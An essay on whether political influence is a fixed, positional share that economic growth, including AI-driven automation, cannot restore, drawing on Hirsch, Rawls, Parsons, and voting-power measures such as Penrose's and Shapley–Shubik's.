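# Political Influence as a Share: Whether Economic Growth Can Make Up for Lost Power

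## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Economic growth can give every member of a society more food, housing and medicine at once. On one view, it cannot also give everyone more say over laws, taxes and the other decisions that bind them all, because political influence is a share of a roughly fixed total, and nobody gains any unless somebody else loses it. People have long thought this way about states. James Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, recounts how the mercantilists, early modern writers on economic policy, believed that a nation could gain wealth or power only at its neighbours' expense. Robert Gilpin, a twentieth-century theorist of international relations, kept this belief only for power. He held that two states may both grow richer, but that the political effect depends on how the growth changes their relative positions. Recent writers on AI have applied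 the idea to citizens, who might grow richer every year in an automated economy and still lose influence to firms, governments or AI systems.

### A town, a firm and a meadow

Suppose the residents of a town together own $90 million, and a firm with a site there, whose owners live elsewhere, has $10 million. Over some years, every resident's wealth doubles and the firm's grows twentyfold, so the residents own $180 million and the firm $200 million. Nobody is poorer, but the residents' share of the combined wealth has dropped from 90 percent to about 47 percent.

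If both sides then doubled their wealth again, the share would stay at 47 percent. When the residents' wealth grows by a factor *g* and the firm's by a factor *h*, the residents' new share is 90*g* / (90*g* + 10*h*), which depends only on the ratio of *h* to *g*. The two shares always add up to one, so they can't both grow, even though both sides' wealth can grow without limit.

That arithmetic does not by itself show that influence is scarce in a way that wealth is not. The philosopher David Estlund (2000), in *Political Quality*, points out that any good looks competitive when written as a fraction. Wealth does too, even though everyone can get richer. Anyone who thinks influence is different therefore has to explain why the fraction matters more for influence.

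Influence over the town council may be something that one side can gain only at the other's expense. The firm wants to build a freight depot on a riverside meadow, most residents want to keep the meadow, and the council will vote. A resident can buy a second car without stopping the firm from buying trucks, but the residents cannot keep the meadow if the firm builds its depot there. Whatever one side spends on persuading the council works against what the other side spends.

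### Influence, and a share of it

The vote on the meadow is a *collective decision* because its single outcome binds everyone in the group, as a law or a tax rate does. Sidney Verba's *Fairness, Equality, and Democracy* similarly describes the work of governments as making decisions that bind a whole collectivity. *Political agency* is a person's or group's capacity to affect such decisions through their own choices.

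*Influence* is how much a party's wishes or actions change the outcome, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A resident who cheers for a result that would have happened anyway has no influence over it. A party's *share of influence* is its influence divided by the total influence of all parties over the same decisions. Its *absolute influence* is how much it can change outcomes, without dividing by that total.

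A group's share of influence can fall while its absolute influence stays the same. Suppose the depot would have a 50 percent chance of approval if nobody campaigned. The residents' campaign lowers that chance by 40 percentage points, the firm's raises it by 10, and the effects simply add. The depot then has a 20 percent chance, and the residents hold 40 of the 50 points of influence, a share of 80 percent. Some years later, the firm can afford a campaign that raises the chance by 40 points. The residents can still move the chance by 40 points, so their absolute influence has not changed, but their share has fallen to half and the depot's chance has risen to 50 percent.

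Now suppose the total were fixed at 50 points. A half share would leave the residents with only 25, so they would lose absolute influence as well as share. A smaller share therefore means a smaller ability to change things when the total is fixed, but not necessarily when it can grow. In this example, the residents do worse on the meadow whether or not the total is fixed.

Estlund, by contrast, uses "influence" for the fraction and "input" for the absolute quantity of a person's political participation, which he measures in money for simplicity. If everyone wrote more letters to their representative, total input would rise and nobody's would fall. He thinks such an increase is valuable because fuller discussion tends to produce better decisions. For example, an onlooker learns more from a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty than from one in which each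 speaks for two. But input is different from absolute influence, since a council may make the same decision after a thousand letters from each side as it would have made after ten from each.

### Formal and effective power

*Formal power* is the power that rules assign. In the town, every adult resident has a vote and the firm has none. *Effective power* is the ability to change outcomes. The years of growth did not change formal power in the town, which has the same voters, council and procedure as before. The firm's new wealth affects what happens to the meadow only if the firm can turn it into effective power, for instance by funding candidates or threatening to take its jobs elsewhere.

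John Rawls, in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), similarly distinguished a liberty from its worth. Two citizens can have the same legal right to run for office while only one has the money and education to use it. Rawls thought this gap was especially wide in politics because the political process is a public facility with "limited space". People with greater means can combine and crowd out those with less, and he was not confident that even economic inequalities that benefit everyone would stay small enough to prevent this. That last point is close to the claim about growth.

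The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) give a formal version of the claim in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*. They separate *de jure* power, which institutions such as elections allocate, from *de facto* power, which groups have because of their wealth, their weapons or their ability to act together. In their model, a landed elite and the citizens compete in every period over economic institutions, such as whether landowners may hold wages down. Democracy gives the citizens more de jure power, and the elite responds by investing more in de facto power, through lobbying, capture of political parties or paramilitaries. In the simplest version of the model, this response cancels the reform completely, and repressive labour institutions are just as likely under democracy as without it. Acemoglu and Robinson call that result special. Once democracy can limit what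 the elite does with its de facto power, the offset is only partial. Their example is the US South, where low-wage plantation agriculture lasted for generations after slavery ended. The model and its historical illustrations show that wealth can undo a formal gain in power, but not how often this happens.

The distinction between formal and effective power affects how to read reassurances about AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and looks to politics for protection against several kinds of disempowerment. That may well be right about formal power. The argument below concerns effective power and is consistent with every citizen keeping the right to vote.

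### The argument in numbered steps

1. The parties to a collective decision divide influence over it among themselves, and the total is roughly fixed.
2. Growth adds resources, but it adds no influence to divide.
3. A party's share follows its resources relative to those of others, and its leverage, meaning the power that comes from being needed, for example as a worker, taxpayer or soldier who could refuse.
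4. Growth driven by AI moves both relative resources and leverage away from citizens.
5. So citizens' share of influence can fall while everyone gets richer.
6. More wealth does not make good that loss.

If shares follow resources and leverage (3), and AI moves both away from citizens (4), then citizens' share falls whether or not the total is fixed. If the total is also fixed (1) and economic growth does not increase it (2), growth cannot make up for the smaller share. Without (1) and (2), citizens might end up with a smaller share of a much larger quantity of influence, as the town's residents did with wealth, and the loss in (6) would be harder to establish.

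A defender of (1) treats politics as zero-sum and influence as something like a positional good, a good whose supply hardly grows. A counterexample would be a case in which some parties gain influence over a decision and nobody loses any. Suppose the state government hands the town control over riverside land. The residents and the firm both gain influence, but the state loses some, so this is not a counterexample. A deadlocked council is a harder case for the defender. Nobody has much influence over what it does, and fixing its procedures would give every party something to influence. Read argues that a variable-sum view of power, on which all sides can gain or lose together, describes real power relations at least as well as the zero-sum view.

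**Growth adds nothing to divide.** Premise (2) would most obviously fail if growth gave people schooling, free time or knowledge that made everyone's participation count for more. In the formal model presented in *The Division of Understanding* (2026), whether this happens depends on the kind of growth. Workers learn about policy through their jobs, so automation changes what voters know even if every displaced worker finds new employment. Two uses of AI can both raise output while one improves voters' understanding and the other reduces it. Firms use AI wherever it frees the most labour and have no reason to consider its effect on understanding. The model alone doesn't settle whether (2) is true, since a better-informed electorate may still face a better-informed opponent, but it suggests that (2) should specify the kind of growth.

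**Shares follow resources and leverage.** If policy tracked what voters want regardless of who owns what, (3) would be false. It could also be true in one country and false in another, because institutions can weaken the link between wealth and influence. Rawls wanted them to do so. He proposed that society pay much of the cost of the political process and keep parties independent of large concentrations of private wealth, so that everyone has a fair chance to affect decisions whatever their economic position. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy can become permanent when its institutions give citizens a large enough advantage. Pensioners are a difficult case for the claim about leverage. Most have stopped working and cannot strike, but governments in democracies court them, presumably because they vote.

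The premise could also fail in the other direction. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered the idea that a group of humans could match the influence of a similarly sized AI with conflicting goals by using a strategy analogous to whatever the AI used to shape the long-run future. He assumed this for the sake of argument and agreed that making it true was a research goal. Wei Dai objected in a reply that humans may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. If Dai is right, people could lose influence faster than they lose resources.

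**AI moves both away from citizens.** The case for (4) starts with ownership. Everyone has one brain and nobody can accumulate more, so labour is spread across the population. Capital is more concentrated, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes ownership of AI services as more concentrated still. Full automation would therefore raise inequality by default. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if most income comes from capital and land, people who own neither will find it increasingly hard to win back relative influence by working. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* adds a feedback loop, in which inequality increases the influence of elites and a weakened democracy then loses the ability to reduce inequality.

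Leverage is separate from income. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* gives the example of strikes, which lose force when production depends on computing power and energy infrastructure instead of large workforces. The essay adds that workers have not yet become economically irrelevant. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, compares the future state to today's oil states, which are funded by resource rents and so have little reason to attend to their citizens. The paper puts most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia at least. This error matters because a country where people live comfortably but have little say over their government fits (5) better than a poor one would.

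Premise (4) would be false if demand for human labour continued, or if ownership of AI capital were spread widely enough that its returns reached most households. *How to Count AIs* treats who receives the gains as a hard economic question that depends on conditions in many markets at once. Redistribution would address the part of the premise about resources, but not obviously the part about leverage, since a household living on government transfers has no work to withhold.

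**From a smaller share to an uncompensated loss.** Step (5) is only the claim that citizens' share of influence *can* fall while everyone gets richer. Writers on AI call such a fall relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. One can accept (5) and reject (6). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the mechanisms for correcting it fail. Estlund notes that people who argue for equal influence tend to consider whether an unequal arrangement could give everyone more *influence*, but not whether it could make everyone better off all things considered. If it could, and if influence is one good among others, then large enough gains in other goods might outweigh a loss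 of influence.

Rawls accepted that kind of trade for most liberties. Poorer citizens get less use out of them, but he counted this as compensated where the poorest would have even less under any other arrangement. He made an exception for the political liberties because the political process sets the laws under which people hold everything else. He did not base the exception on political life being the highest good, and he expected most people in a modern state to care more about other things. A resident who never walked in the meadow and now owns a bigger house may have lost nothing she wanted when the depot was built. But if next year's vote is on the tax that pays for her children's school, the same loss of influence could cost her some of the wealth that was supposed to make up for it.

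## Positional goods, and whether political influence is one

More growth could restore that resident's influence only if influence is something growth can supply. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, the economist Fred Hirsch (1976) argued that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone who wants social distinction, exclusive access or a position of leadership. He called such goods positional. If political influence is positional, its total hardly grows when the economy does, and the first two premises of the argument are close to true.

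### The material and the positional economy

Hirsch never gave a clear definition of a positional good, so Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, pieces one together from how he used the term. Hirsch divided the economy into a material and a positional part. The *material economy* covers output that can keep rising per hour of labour: physical goods, and services that machines can take over without customers noticing a loss of quality. The *positional economy* covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce for physical or social reasons, or that get worse as more people use them. Cars belong to the material economy because, although they are scarce today, factories can make more of them. A town's riverside meadow belongs to the positional economy because the town cannot get a second one, however productive its residents become.

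The distinction owes something to the economist Roy Harrod, who asked in a 1958 essay whether growth could ever leave people with all they wanted. He used *democratic wealth* to mean whatever everyone could have, and *oligarchic wealth* to mean what a minority can enjoy but the majority never could. His second category includes an address in the choicest part of New York, an old masterpiece, and a mansion that takes a large staff to run, since the staff could not all have staffs of their own. Hirsch treated the two distinctions as the same, but Tyssedal thinks they only overlap. For example, a congested road is positional today, but a new road might eventually make room for everybody.

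Political influence can be either democratic or oligarchic wealth in Harrod's sense. Every adult can have an equal vote, so an equal say is democratic. A larger say than average is oligarchic, because not everyone can be above average and only one side can have more than half. The council could hear out every resident who wanted it, but to keep the meadow, the residents need a larger say than the firm.

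Hirsch traced this sort of scarcity to several causes. Landscapes and Old Masters are physically scarce because nobody can make more of them. Status symbols are scarce in a directly social way, because people enjoy them only when others do without, and making more of them spoils that enjoyment. People enjoy other goods, such as a quiet road or an undiscovered beach, for what they are, but too many users make them worse. Hirsch called this *incidental* social scarcity. He counted shared leadership as an example, since he took leading jointly to be less enjoyable than leading alone.

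Influence looks mostly like a case of incidental scarcity. The residents want a say because of the meadow, and they would want it just as much if nobody could see that they had it. The firm's lobbying still makes their say worth less. Tyssedal stresses that people will compete wastefully for a desirable good in fixed supply even if none of them cares about status, so a worry about relative standing need not come from envy.

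### Crowding, auctions and harder screening

More people usually want a positional good than can have it, and Hirsch described three possible results. If nothing limits access, the good becomes crowded. For example, families move to a suburb for the space and the nearby countryside, until there is less space and another suburb separates them from the countryside. If property rights or zoning rules limit access, the good goes to the highest bidders, as leisure land does. If selectors choose people by their qualifications, they can raise the requirements.

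A general rise in incomes doesn't help the losing bidders in an auction. Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of the hundred most wanted Picassos. The person whose bid ranks 101st gets none of them, even if her income rises and the gap between her and the hundredth bidder shrinks, as long as she stays behind.

Hirsch illustrates harder screening with leadership jobs, the most political of his cases. Holt (2016), in *Three Distributive Problems of the Twenty Fist Century*, explains why a growing economy cannot simply create more of them. A leadership post concentrates authority, and sharing that authority among more people leaves each with less. When more people want the posts, selectors therefore require more credentials, candidates earn more, and the requirement rises again. Those who miss out take jobs at the next level down and displace people with fewer credentials. Hirsch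 thought that such races waste the resources spent on credentials and disappoint many of the people who earn them.

Suppose a town council has nine seats and economic growth doubles the number of residents who go to university. Twice as many residents could then list a degree on their campaign leaflets, but only nine can serve at a time. The town may still get a better council. Donald Hirsch, son of the economist Fred Hirsch, makes a similar point about education in *Note Biografiche*, the University of Ferrara's notes on his father's life and ideas. He argues that education is neither zero-sum nor purely positional if a broadly educated workforce makes the whole economy more productive, though he adds that its positional side may be growing.

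Crowding and bidding occur in politics too. A public hearing on the depot lasts two hours whether ten people or two hundred ask to speak, and the last advertising slots before an election go to whoever pays most. Whether growth makes these contests fiercer depends partly on what people want once they are richer. Hirsch thought that people who have enough food, clothing and shelter turn to positional goods, and so find growth disappointing. Holt conjectures that spending on cars and refrigerators levels off as incomes rise, while spending on positional goods takes a growing share. Both were thinking mainly of land and jobs. It is less clear that people want more political influence as they get richer, and Rawls expected most citizens to care more about other things. A firm with business before the council has a stronger reason to keep seeking influence.

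Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game, and later writers have taken this for granted. Tyssedal points out that this is strictly true only when supply is absolutely fixed, as with Vermeer's paintings, which can only be acquired from someone who already has one. When supply can grow a little, "zero-sum" is only roughly accurate. For example, a newcomer can move into a leafy suburb without anyone leaving if a builder adds one more house.

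Much of the competition Hirsch described is negative-sum rather than zero-sum, because the rivals use up effort and money while the supply stays the same. Freiman (2012), in *Equal Political Liberties*, describes politics this way. When every firm seeks subsidies or tax exemptions because its competitors do, all of them spend resources and none gains power.

The paper *Polycentric status contests* models how the supply of positional goods responds to changes in their prices, and its predictions are surprisingly optimistic. This optimism is probably more justified for offices and honours than for decisions. A town can give more people something to chair by setting up a parks board, a youth council and a planning forum, but it still makes only one decision about a particular meadow.

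### Three definitions and three test cases

Most people who write about positional goods today use the term differently from Hirsch. Economists tend to follow Robert Frank, for whom a good is positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. A nice suit is one of his examples. Philosophers tend to follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who in 2006 defined positional goods as those whose absolute value to their holders depends on where the holders stand in the distribution. Their main examples were education, legal representation and political input, their term for the means of influence in a democratic contest. Tyssedal's version of Hirsch's definition mentions neither comparison nor rank, and defines a positional good as a scarce good whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

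The definitions do not always agree about a vote, a council seat and a campaign advertisement.

| | Hirsch: supply is nearly fixed | Frank: value depends heavily on comparison | Brighouse and Swift: value depends on place in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote | Yes, because extra votes dilute the rest | Yes, if some votes weigh more than others | Yes, if some people have more votes than others |
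| A council seat | Yes | More for the chair than for an ordinary seat | Yes, especially for a party counting its seats |
| A campaign advertisement | No, though voters' attention is scarce | Yes | Yes |

A vote is the least obvious case for Hirsch's definition, because a legislature can create as many votes as it likes. But if it gave everyone a second vote, each voter would still have the same fraction of the total. If it gave a second vote to everyone except one resident, her single vote would be worth less than before, as Freiman notes about such cases.

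A person's influence depends on how many people vote as well as on how much each vote counts. In a club of nine members and in a city of 900,000 voters, everyone has one vote and equal rank, but a vote in the club is far more likely to decide the outcome. Neither Frank's definition nor Brighouse and Swift's explains this difference, because comparison and rank are the same in both places. On Hirsch's definition, the difference is clearly due to crowding, because more people in the city share control of one outcome.

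Adding seats to the council has the same effect. Going from nine members to eleven cuts each member's share of the votes from about 11 percent to about 9 percent. Freiman argues that any real power new seats have is taken from existing seats, other offices or the citizens. A seat's value also depends on who holds the others. Four seats out of nine are worth little to a party if a single rival holds the other five, but a good deal if those five are split among several small parties. Frank's definition fits the chair best, since any ranking has only one top place, while an ordinary member may value the seat mainly for its authority over the town.

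A leaflet isn't positional by Hirsch's test, because printers can produce as many as the residents and the firm will pay for. But it is positional for Frank and for Brighouse and Swift, because it helps the residents less when the firm sends out ten. Tyssedal connects these ideas by explaining that people use education and political input, whose worth depends on what their rivals have, to compete for things in nearly fixed supply, such as attractive jobs and power. He considers the fixed supply more basic. That seems right for politics, and it explains the premise that growth adds no influence to divide, since growth can pay for more leaflets but the vote on the meadow still has only one winner.

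Brighouse and Swift argued that if the worth of one person's holding depends on another's, cutting the larger holding makes the person with the smaller one better off in some respect. *Priority and Position* remarks that this reasoning reaches egalitarian conclusions without egalitarian premises, since even someone who cares only about the badly off would have a reason to cut. Tyssedal rejects Brighouse and Swift's conclusion, imagining ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone is brought down to the level of the least educated, employers must find another way to choose, but seven people still go without one of the jobs.

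Campaigning may differ from competing for a job, which goes to whoever ranks highest, however small the margin. A campaign may have more effect the further it outweighs the other side's. In the earlier depot example, the residents' chance of keeping the meadow fell as the firm's campaign grew, even though their own campaign never weakened. So Brighouse and Swift could be right about political input even if they are wrong about education. Estlund accepts unequal input where it increases the total, so he would resist cuts that left too little campaigning overall.

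Fixed supply also matters less when people can get a good substitute, a condition that Tyssedal finds implicit in Hirsch. A family that loses an argument over the public school can pay for a private one, and growth lets more families afford this. Nobody can buy a private version of the tax code, the criminal law or a decision to go to war, although the very rich can come close by moving abroad. The fixed supply of influence therefore matters more for some decisions than for others.

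### Why Rawls singled out the political liberties

Rawls thought the political process had limited space, which is a shortage of this kind, so he expected wealth to matter more for political rights than for other basic rights. A rich campaign can leave a poor one without an audience, whereas a rich congregation can build a cathedral without stopping a poorer one from worshipping. Rawls concluded that society should guarantee the *fair value* of the political liberties, meaning that everyone, rich or poor, has a roughly equal chance to hold office and affect decisions.

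Rawls considered extending the guarantee to all the basic liberties and rejected every version. He thought equal shares of all income and wealth would be irrational because they would mean giving up gains from efficiency. A fixed bundle of goods for everyone would be superfluous, because his *difference principle* already requires economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The last version would give people whatever their deepest commitments require. The state would then pay for some citizens' pilgrimages and cathedrals and give much less to those whose faith costs little, which he expected to cause religious strife.

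Edmundson (2020), in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?*, notes that Rawls never clearly stated how the parties to his imagined social contract would reason their way to the guarantee, and reconstructs the argument from two strands in his work. The argument also depends heavily on what "space" means. Offices, parliamentary time and voters' attention are all limited, and voters have no more hours in the day now that anyone can publish to the whole world. Rawls's worry holds even if these limits are not exactly fixed, as long as the space grows more slowly than the resources of those who want to fill it.

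Freiman makes the stronger assumption that the total political power is fixed, and says that relative wealth then becomes crucial. But he also thinks that being able to get more of something makes no difference unless people want more of it. Rich and poor people own about the same number of combs, presumably because the rich don't want to stockpile them, and the same could in principle be true of political power. He makes this point in arguing against relying on economic equality to produce political equality. The comparison seems weakest where a political decision is worth a lot of money to somebody, as the depot is to the firm.

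### Two people and a cake

Limited space makes influence positional through scarcity. Some philosophers who hold that everyone should have enough of a say, though not necessarily an equal one, think influence would be positional even without scarcity. They imagine two self-interested people, here called Ann and Ben, dividing a cake.

If Ann takes more than half of a cake, Ben gets less than half. This positionality is extrinsic to cake because it comes from scarcity. With enough cakes, Ben can eat his fill whatever Ann takes. Now suppose that they vote on how to divide the cake, and Ann has 51 percent of the votes. Ann decides, and Ben's 49 percent gets him no more than 1 percent would. Adding more cakes doesn't change this. Ben may well end up with plenty, but only because there is more than Ann can eat. On this view, the positionality of a say is intrinsic, because Ann's larger say itself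 makes Ben's worthless.

The same philosophers conclude that an unequal say always leaves somebody with too little say. That is hard to deny for Ann and Ben, but doubtful in a large electorate. Giving one random person among five million voters a second vote makes almost no difference to anyone else, and the philosophers leave open whether the others would still have enough of a say.

Ben's 49 percent of the votes gives him no power because he and Ann decide by majority rule. If any division needed both people's consent, Ben could block whatever he disliked, and Ann's extra votes would not matter. If they picked one vote at random and followed it, Ben would get his way 49 percent of the time.

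Even under majority rule, adding a third person can change how much influence a share of the votes gives. Suppose Ann has 49 percent of the votes, Ben 48 and Cal 3. Any two of them make a majority, so Cal's 3 percent is as useful as Ann's 49, and Ann has to worry that the other two will join to outvote her. But if one person has more than half the votes, the others cannot outvote that person even together, as when Ann has 51 percent, Ben 30 and Cal 19.

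In a real electorate, the 51 percent is usually many people rather than one. They agree about the depot but may disagree about the school tax, so people who lose one vote can hope to win another. A permanent minority has no such hope, which puts it in Ben's position even though each member has as many votes as anyone else.

If there are three cakes and Ann has 51 percent of the votes on each, she takes all three, so a longer agenda does not by itself help Ben. But suppose each of them has a stock of votes to spread over the three decisions, 51 for Ann and 49 for Ben. If Ann puts 17 on each cake, Ben can put 24 on two of them and win both. Ann might guess his plan, but she doesn't have enough votes to be sure of winning all three. Money and effort in politics are more like this stock of votes than a fixed 51 percent, since people choose where to spend them. That can favour the side with less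 to spend overall, which may be the firm. It cares about little in the town besides the depot, while the residents have thirty other matters to attend to.

Ben can also get some cake by bargaining, though his votes have nothing to do with it. If he does the baking, Ann has good reason to leave him a slice today so that he bakes another cake tomorrow. He would have the same leverage with 1 percent of the votes, or with none. So a minority holder does have influence when he can withhold something the majority holder wants, but only for as long as she needs him to provide it. If Ann buys a machine that bakes without him, Ben is left with only his 49 percent of the votes.

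## Whether one party's gain in influence must be another's loss

When Ann and Ben voted on their cake, any influence one of them gained came from the other. The argument's first premise extends this to politics in general by treating total influence as roughly fixed. Theorists of power have long disagreed about whether it is fixed, partly because they use "power" to mean different abilities. Voting allows a more exact test, because one can define each voter's influence as a number, add the numbers and see whether the total changes.

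### Power as an advantage over rivals

Thomas Hobbes stated the zero-sum view in *The Elements of Law*, which he finished in 1640. He argued that because one man's power resists and hinders another's, only the excess of the stronger over the weaker counts as power, and "equal powers opposed, destroy one another". If the residents and the firm push equally hard in opposite directions over the riverside depot, neither has any power in Hobbes's sense, and economic growth that doubled the strength of both would not change that.

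The idea that one party can gain power only if another loses it is far older than Hobbes. Read cites Benedict Anderson, who found that the Javanese traditionally believed the amount of power in the universe was constant, so one person could gain power only if it decreased elsewhere. Anderson suspected that Europeans also thought of power only in this way until the Industrial Revolution. That was also when people began to see wealth grow decade after decade, so the two changes may be connected. Machiavelli accepted that the Senate and the people of Rome could both gain power, but only by conquering somebody else.

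In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small and irresponsible class was gathering more and more of the real power in the United States. According to Talcott Parsons, Mills saw power as a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing other groups from getting what they want. Parsons was summarizing a view he opposed, but his summary fits the worry about citizens and firms well.

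The political scientist William Riker recommended in 1962 that analysts treat democratic politics as purely zero-sum. He made this simplifying assumption to study one precise problem, how to win, although he knew that rivals also have interests in common.

Robert Gilpin's claim that only relative power counts between states, even when both grow richer, has a firmer basis. He belonged to the realist school of international relations, which judges a state's power by its ability to win a war. Two enemies cannot both become more likely to defeat each other, so power in that sense is zero-sum. An election between two candidates is zero-sum for the same reason. But Read leaves open whether the realists' reasoning applies to domestic politics, and citizens want many things from politics besides beating each other. If the town's only bridge is falling down, the residents and the firm both get what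 they want when the council repairs it.

Read mainly objects that zero-sum theorists count only conflict as power and take cooperation for granted. The rules that let rivals compete without violence are a political achievement that people have to maintain. The sociologist Mark Haugaard argues that such rules increase the total amount of power, because the loser of an election keeps the ability to act and may win the next one, while the loser of a violent struggle may stay powerless permanently. Read accepts this only where losers have a real chance of winning later, which a permanent minority lacks.

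### Power as a capacity that can grow

Parsons answered Mills by comparing power to wealth. A society has to produce wealth before anyone can divide it, and he thought the same was true of power. He defined power as the capacity to mobilise a society's resources for goals it has publicly committed to. In a 1963 paper he compared government to banking. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, the bank lends to firms that invest, and the economy ends up with more credit and more wealth. Similarly, citizens who trust their government take on new obligations to obey it, and the government can then do things it could not do before. Parsons's example was the New Deal, the expansion of the US government's role in the economy in the 1930s.

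Power can also shrink in this theory, as credit does when depositors all withdraw their money at once. Parsons thought that McCarthyism, the hunt for disloyal Americans in the 1950s, had this effect because it destroyed the trust on which legitimate power depends. When power is neither expanding nor collapsing, politics is routine, like an economy without new investment, and one party's gain is another's loss. The first premise would then be true of a political system whose total power stays the same. The deadlocked council, which was a hard case for the premise, seems to be a system whose total power has shrunk.

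Read considers Parsons's theory the most complete variable-sum theory so far, but sees a large gap in it, because Parsons follows the power of the system as a whole and never explains how much of it reaches particular people. Read compares him to an economist who can track GDP but can't say anything about median household income. The sociologist Michael Mann applied Parsons's idea to the first states, which arose around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. Their collective power grew enormously, but Mann speculates that most of their inhabitants lost by it because they could no longer leave the territory or its rulers. Growth in total power therefore helps citizens only if they get some of it, and Parsons could be right that the total can grow even if Mills was right about who held power.

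The philosopher Hannah Arendt had a different reason for denying that power is a fixed stock. She held that power arises when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. It belongs to the group and never to an individual, so nobody can save it up or buy it. Residents who start meeting about the meadow have, in her sense, created power without taking any from the firm, which has as much money and as many lawyers as before. But if their meetings make the depot less likely, the firm has still lost influence over that decision.

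Read thinks Arendt's account has the opposite fault from Riker's, because she reserves the word "power" for cooperation. She called power and violence opposites, yet attributed the American defeat in Vietnam to the superior organisation of guerrillas who, as Read points out, used violence very effectively. Read wants, but does not claim to have, a theory that allows for mutual gains, mutual losses and transfers without favouring any of them in advance, and that explains which people gain.

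### Power to do things and power over people

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two abilities. *Power to* is the ability to bring something about, and *power over* is the ability to change what other people do. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, which doesn't require a rival. A farmer who buys a better plough gains power in this sense without reducing her neighbours' power. Hobbes reached his zero-sum conclusion by also assuming that good things are scarce and that there is little trust or enforceable law.

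Growth plainly increases people's power to do things. Its effect on power over people is harder to work out, because this kind of power need not come at anyone's expense either. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A good teacher has such power and uses it for the pupil's benefit. The power theorist Steven Lukes at first counted an effect on someone as power only if it went against that person's interests. By 2005 he had changed his mind and treated such effects as just one kind of power, which he called "domination".

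Two parties can even gain power over each other at the same time, as the international relations scholar David Baldwin pointed out. Two villages that each grow their own food and make their own cloth have no leverage over each other. If one specialises in grain and the other in cloth, both get richer, and both gain leverage because each can now hurt the other by refusing to trade. If the grain village later acquires its own looms, it gets richer again, but the cloth village loses its leverage. So the effect of growth on power over people depends on whether growth makes them need each other more or less.

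Growth can also give people collective influence over things that nobody controlled before. A poor town can do little about cholera in its drinking water, so a vote on it would change little. Once the town can afford sewers and a treatment plant, the council can decide whether to build them, and residents gain influence over whether their children fall ill. No one has to lose influence for this to happen, so it is a counterexample to the second premise, that growth adds no influence to divide.

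A defender of the premise can reply that it applies to each decision separately. For example, the residents and a water company will still compete over where the plant goes and what the water costs. That is fair, but it makes the premise less alarming. A resident might prefer half the say over a council that can stop an epidemic to nine tenths of the say over a council that can't.

A council that gains the power to prevent epidemics may also gain the power to quarantine a household, close its well and tax it to pay for the sewers. The household then loses control over some things it used to decide for itself, and whether it gains overall depends partly on its say in the council's decisions. Economic growth also doesn't guarantee that the town will have new collective decisions to make. If a private company builds the treatment plant and runs it as it likes, people can do more about cholera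 than before, but the town may have no more influence over it.

### Three voters and two rules

In voting, one can calculate influence exactly instead of relying on examples like these. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the oldest systematic measure in 1946. He defined a voter's power as the chance that changing her vote would change the result, assuming that everybody votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no.

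Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain how this measure separates influence from luck. If *r* is the chance that a voter ends up on the winning side, her power is 2*r* − 1. For example, Luxembourg had one of the seventeen votes in the European Community's council in 1958, and a proposal needed twelve to pass. The other countries had four or two votes each, so their yes votes always added up to an even number, and Luxembourg's vote could never raise the total from eleven to twelve. Luxembourg still won half the time by luck, so its *r* was one half and its power was zero, although it had about 6 percent of the votes.

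In a committee of three under majority rule, a member decides the outcome when the other two disagree. That happens in two of the four ways they can vote, so her chance of deciding is 1/2. If the committee requires unanimity, she decides only when both of the others vote yes, so her chance is 1/4. The three members' chances sum to 3/2 under majority rule and 3/4 under unanimity. Switching from unanimity to majority rule doubles every member's influence.

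The best-known rival measure does not reflect this change. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed it in 1954 as an estimate of the share each voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. One way to compute it is to line the voters up in every possible order and find the fraction of orders in which each voter completes a winning group. In the committee of three, the second person in line does this under majority rule, and the last person does it under unanimity. Each member stands in that place in a third of the orders, so each has an index of 1/3 under both rules. The indices always sum to 1 because exactly one person completes a winning group in each order. This total follows from the definition of the index, so it is not evidence that influence itself is scarce.

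Felsenthal and Machover describe the two ideas as influence over the outcome and a share of a prize. They credit the sociologist James Coleman with seeing the difference in 1971. He objected that a group usually has to decide whether to act, not how to divide a prize, and that everyone then lives with the consequences. The depot is a decision of this kind, since the trucks will drive past the houses of both supporters and opponents. Cabinet posts are more like a prize. So a politician who mainly wants office has good reason to see politics as zero-sum, more so than a citizen who mainly wants good laws.

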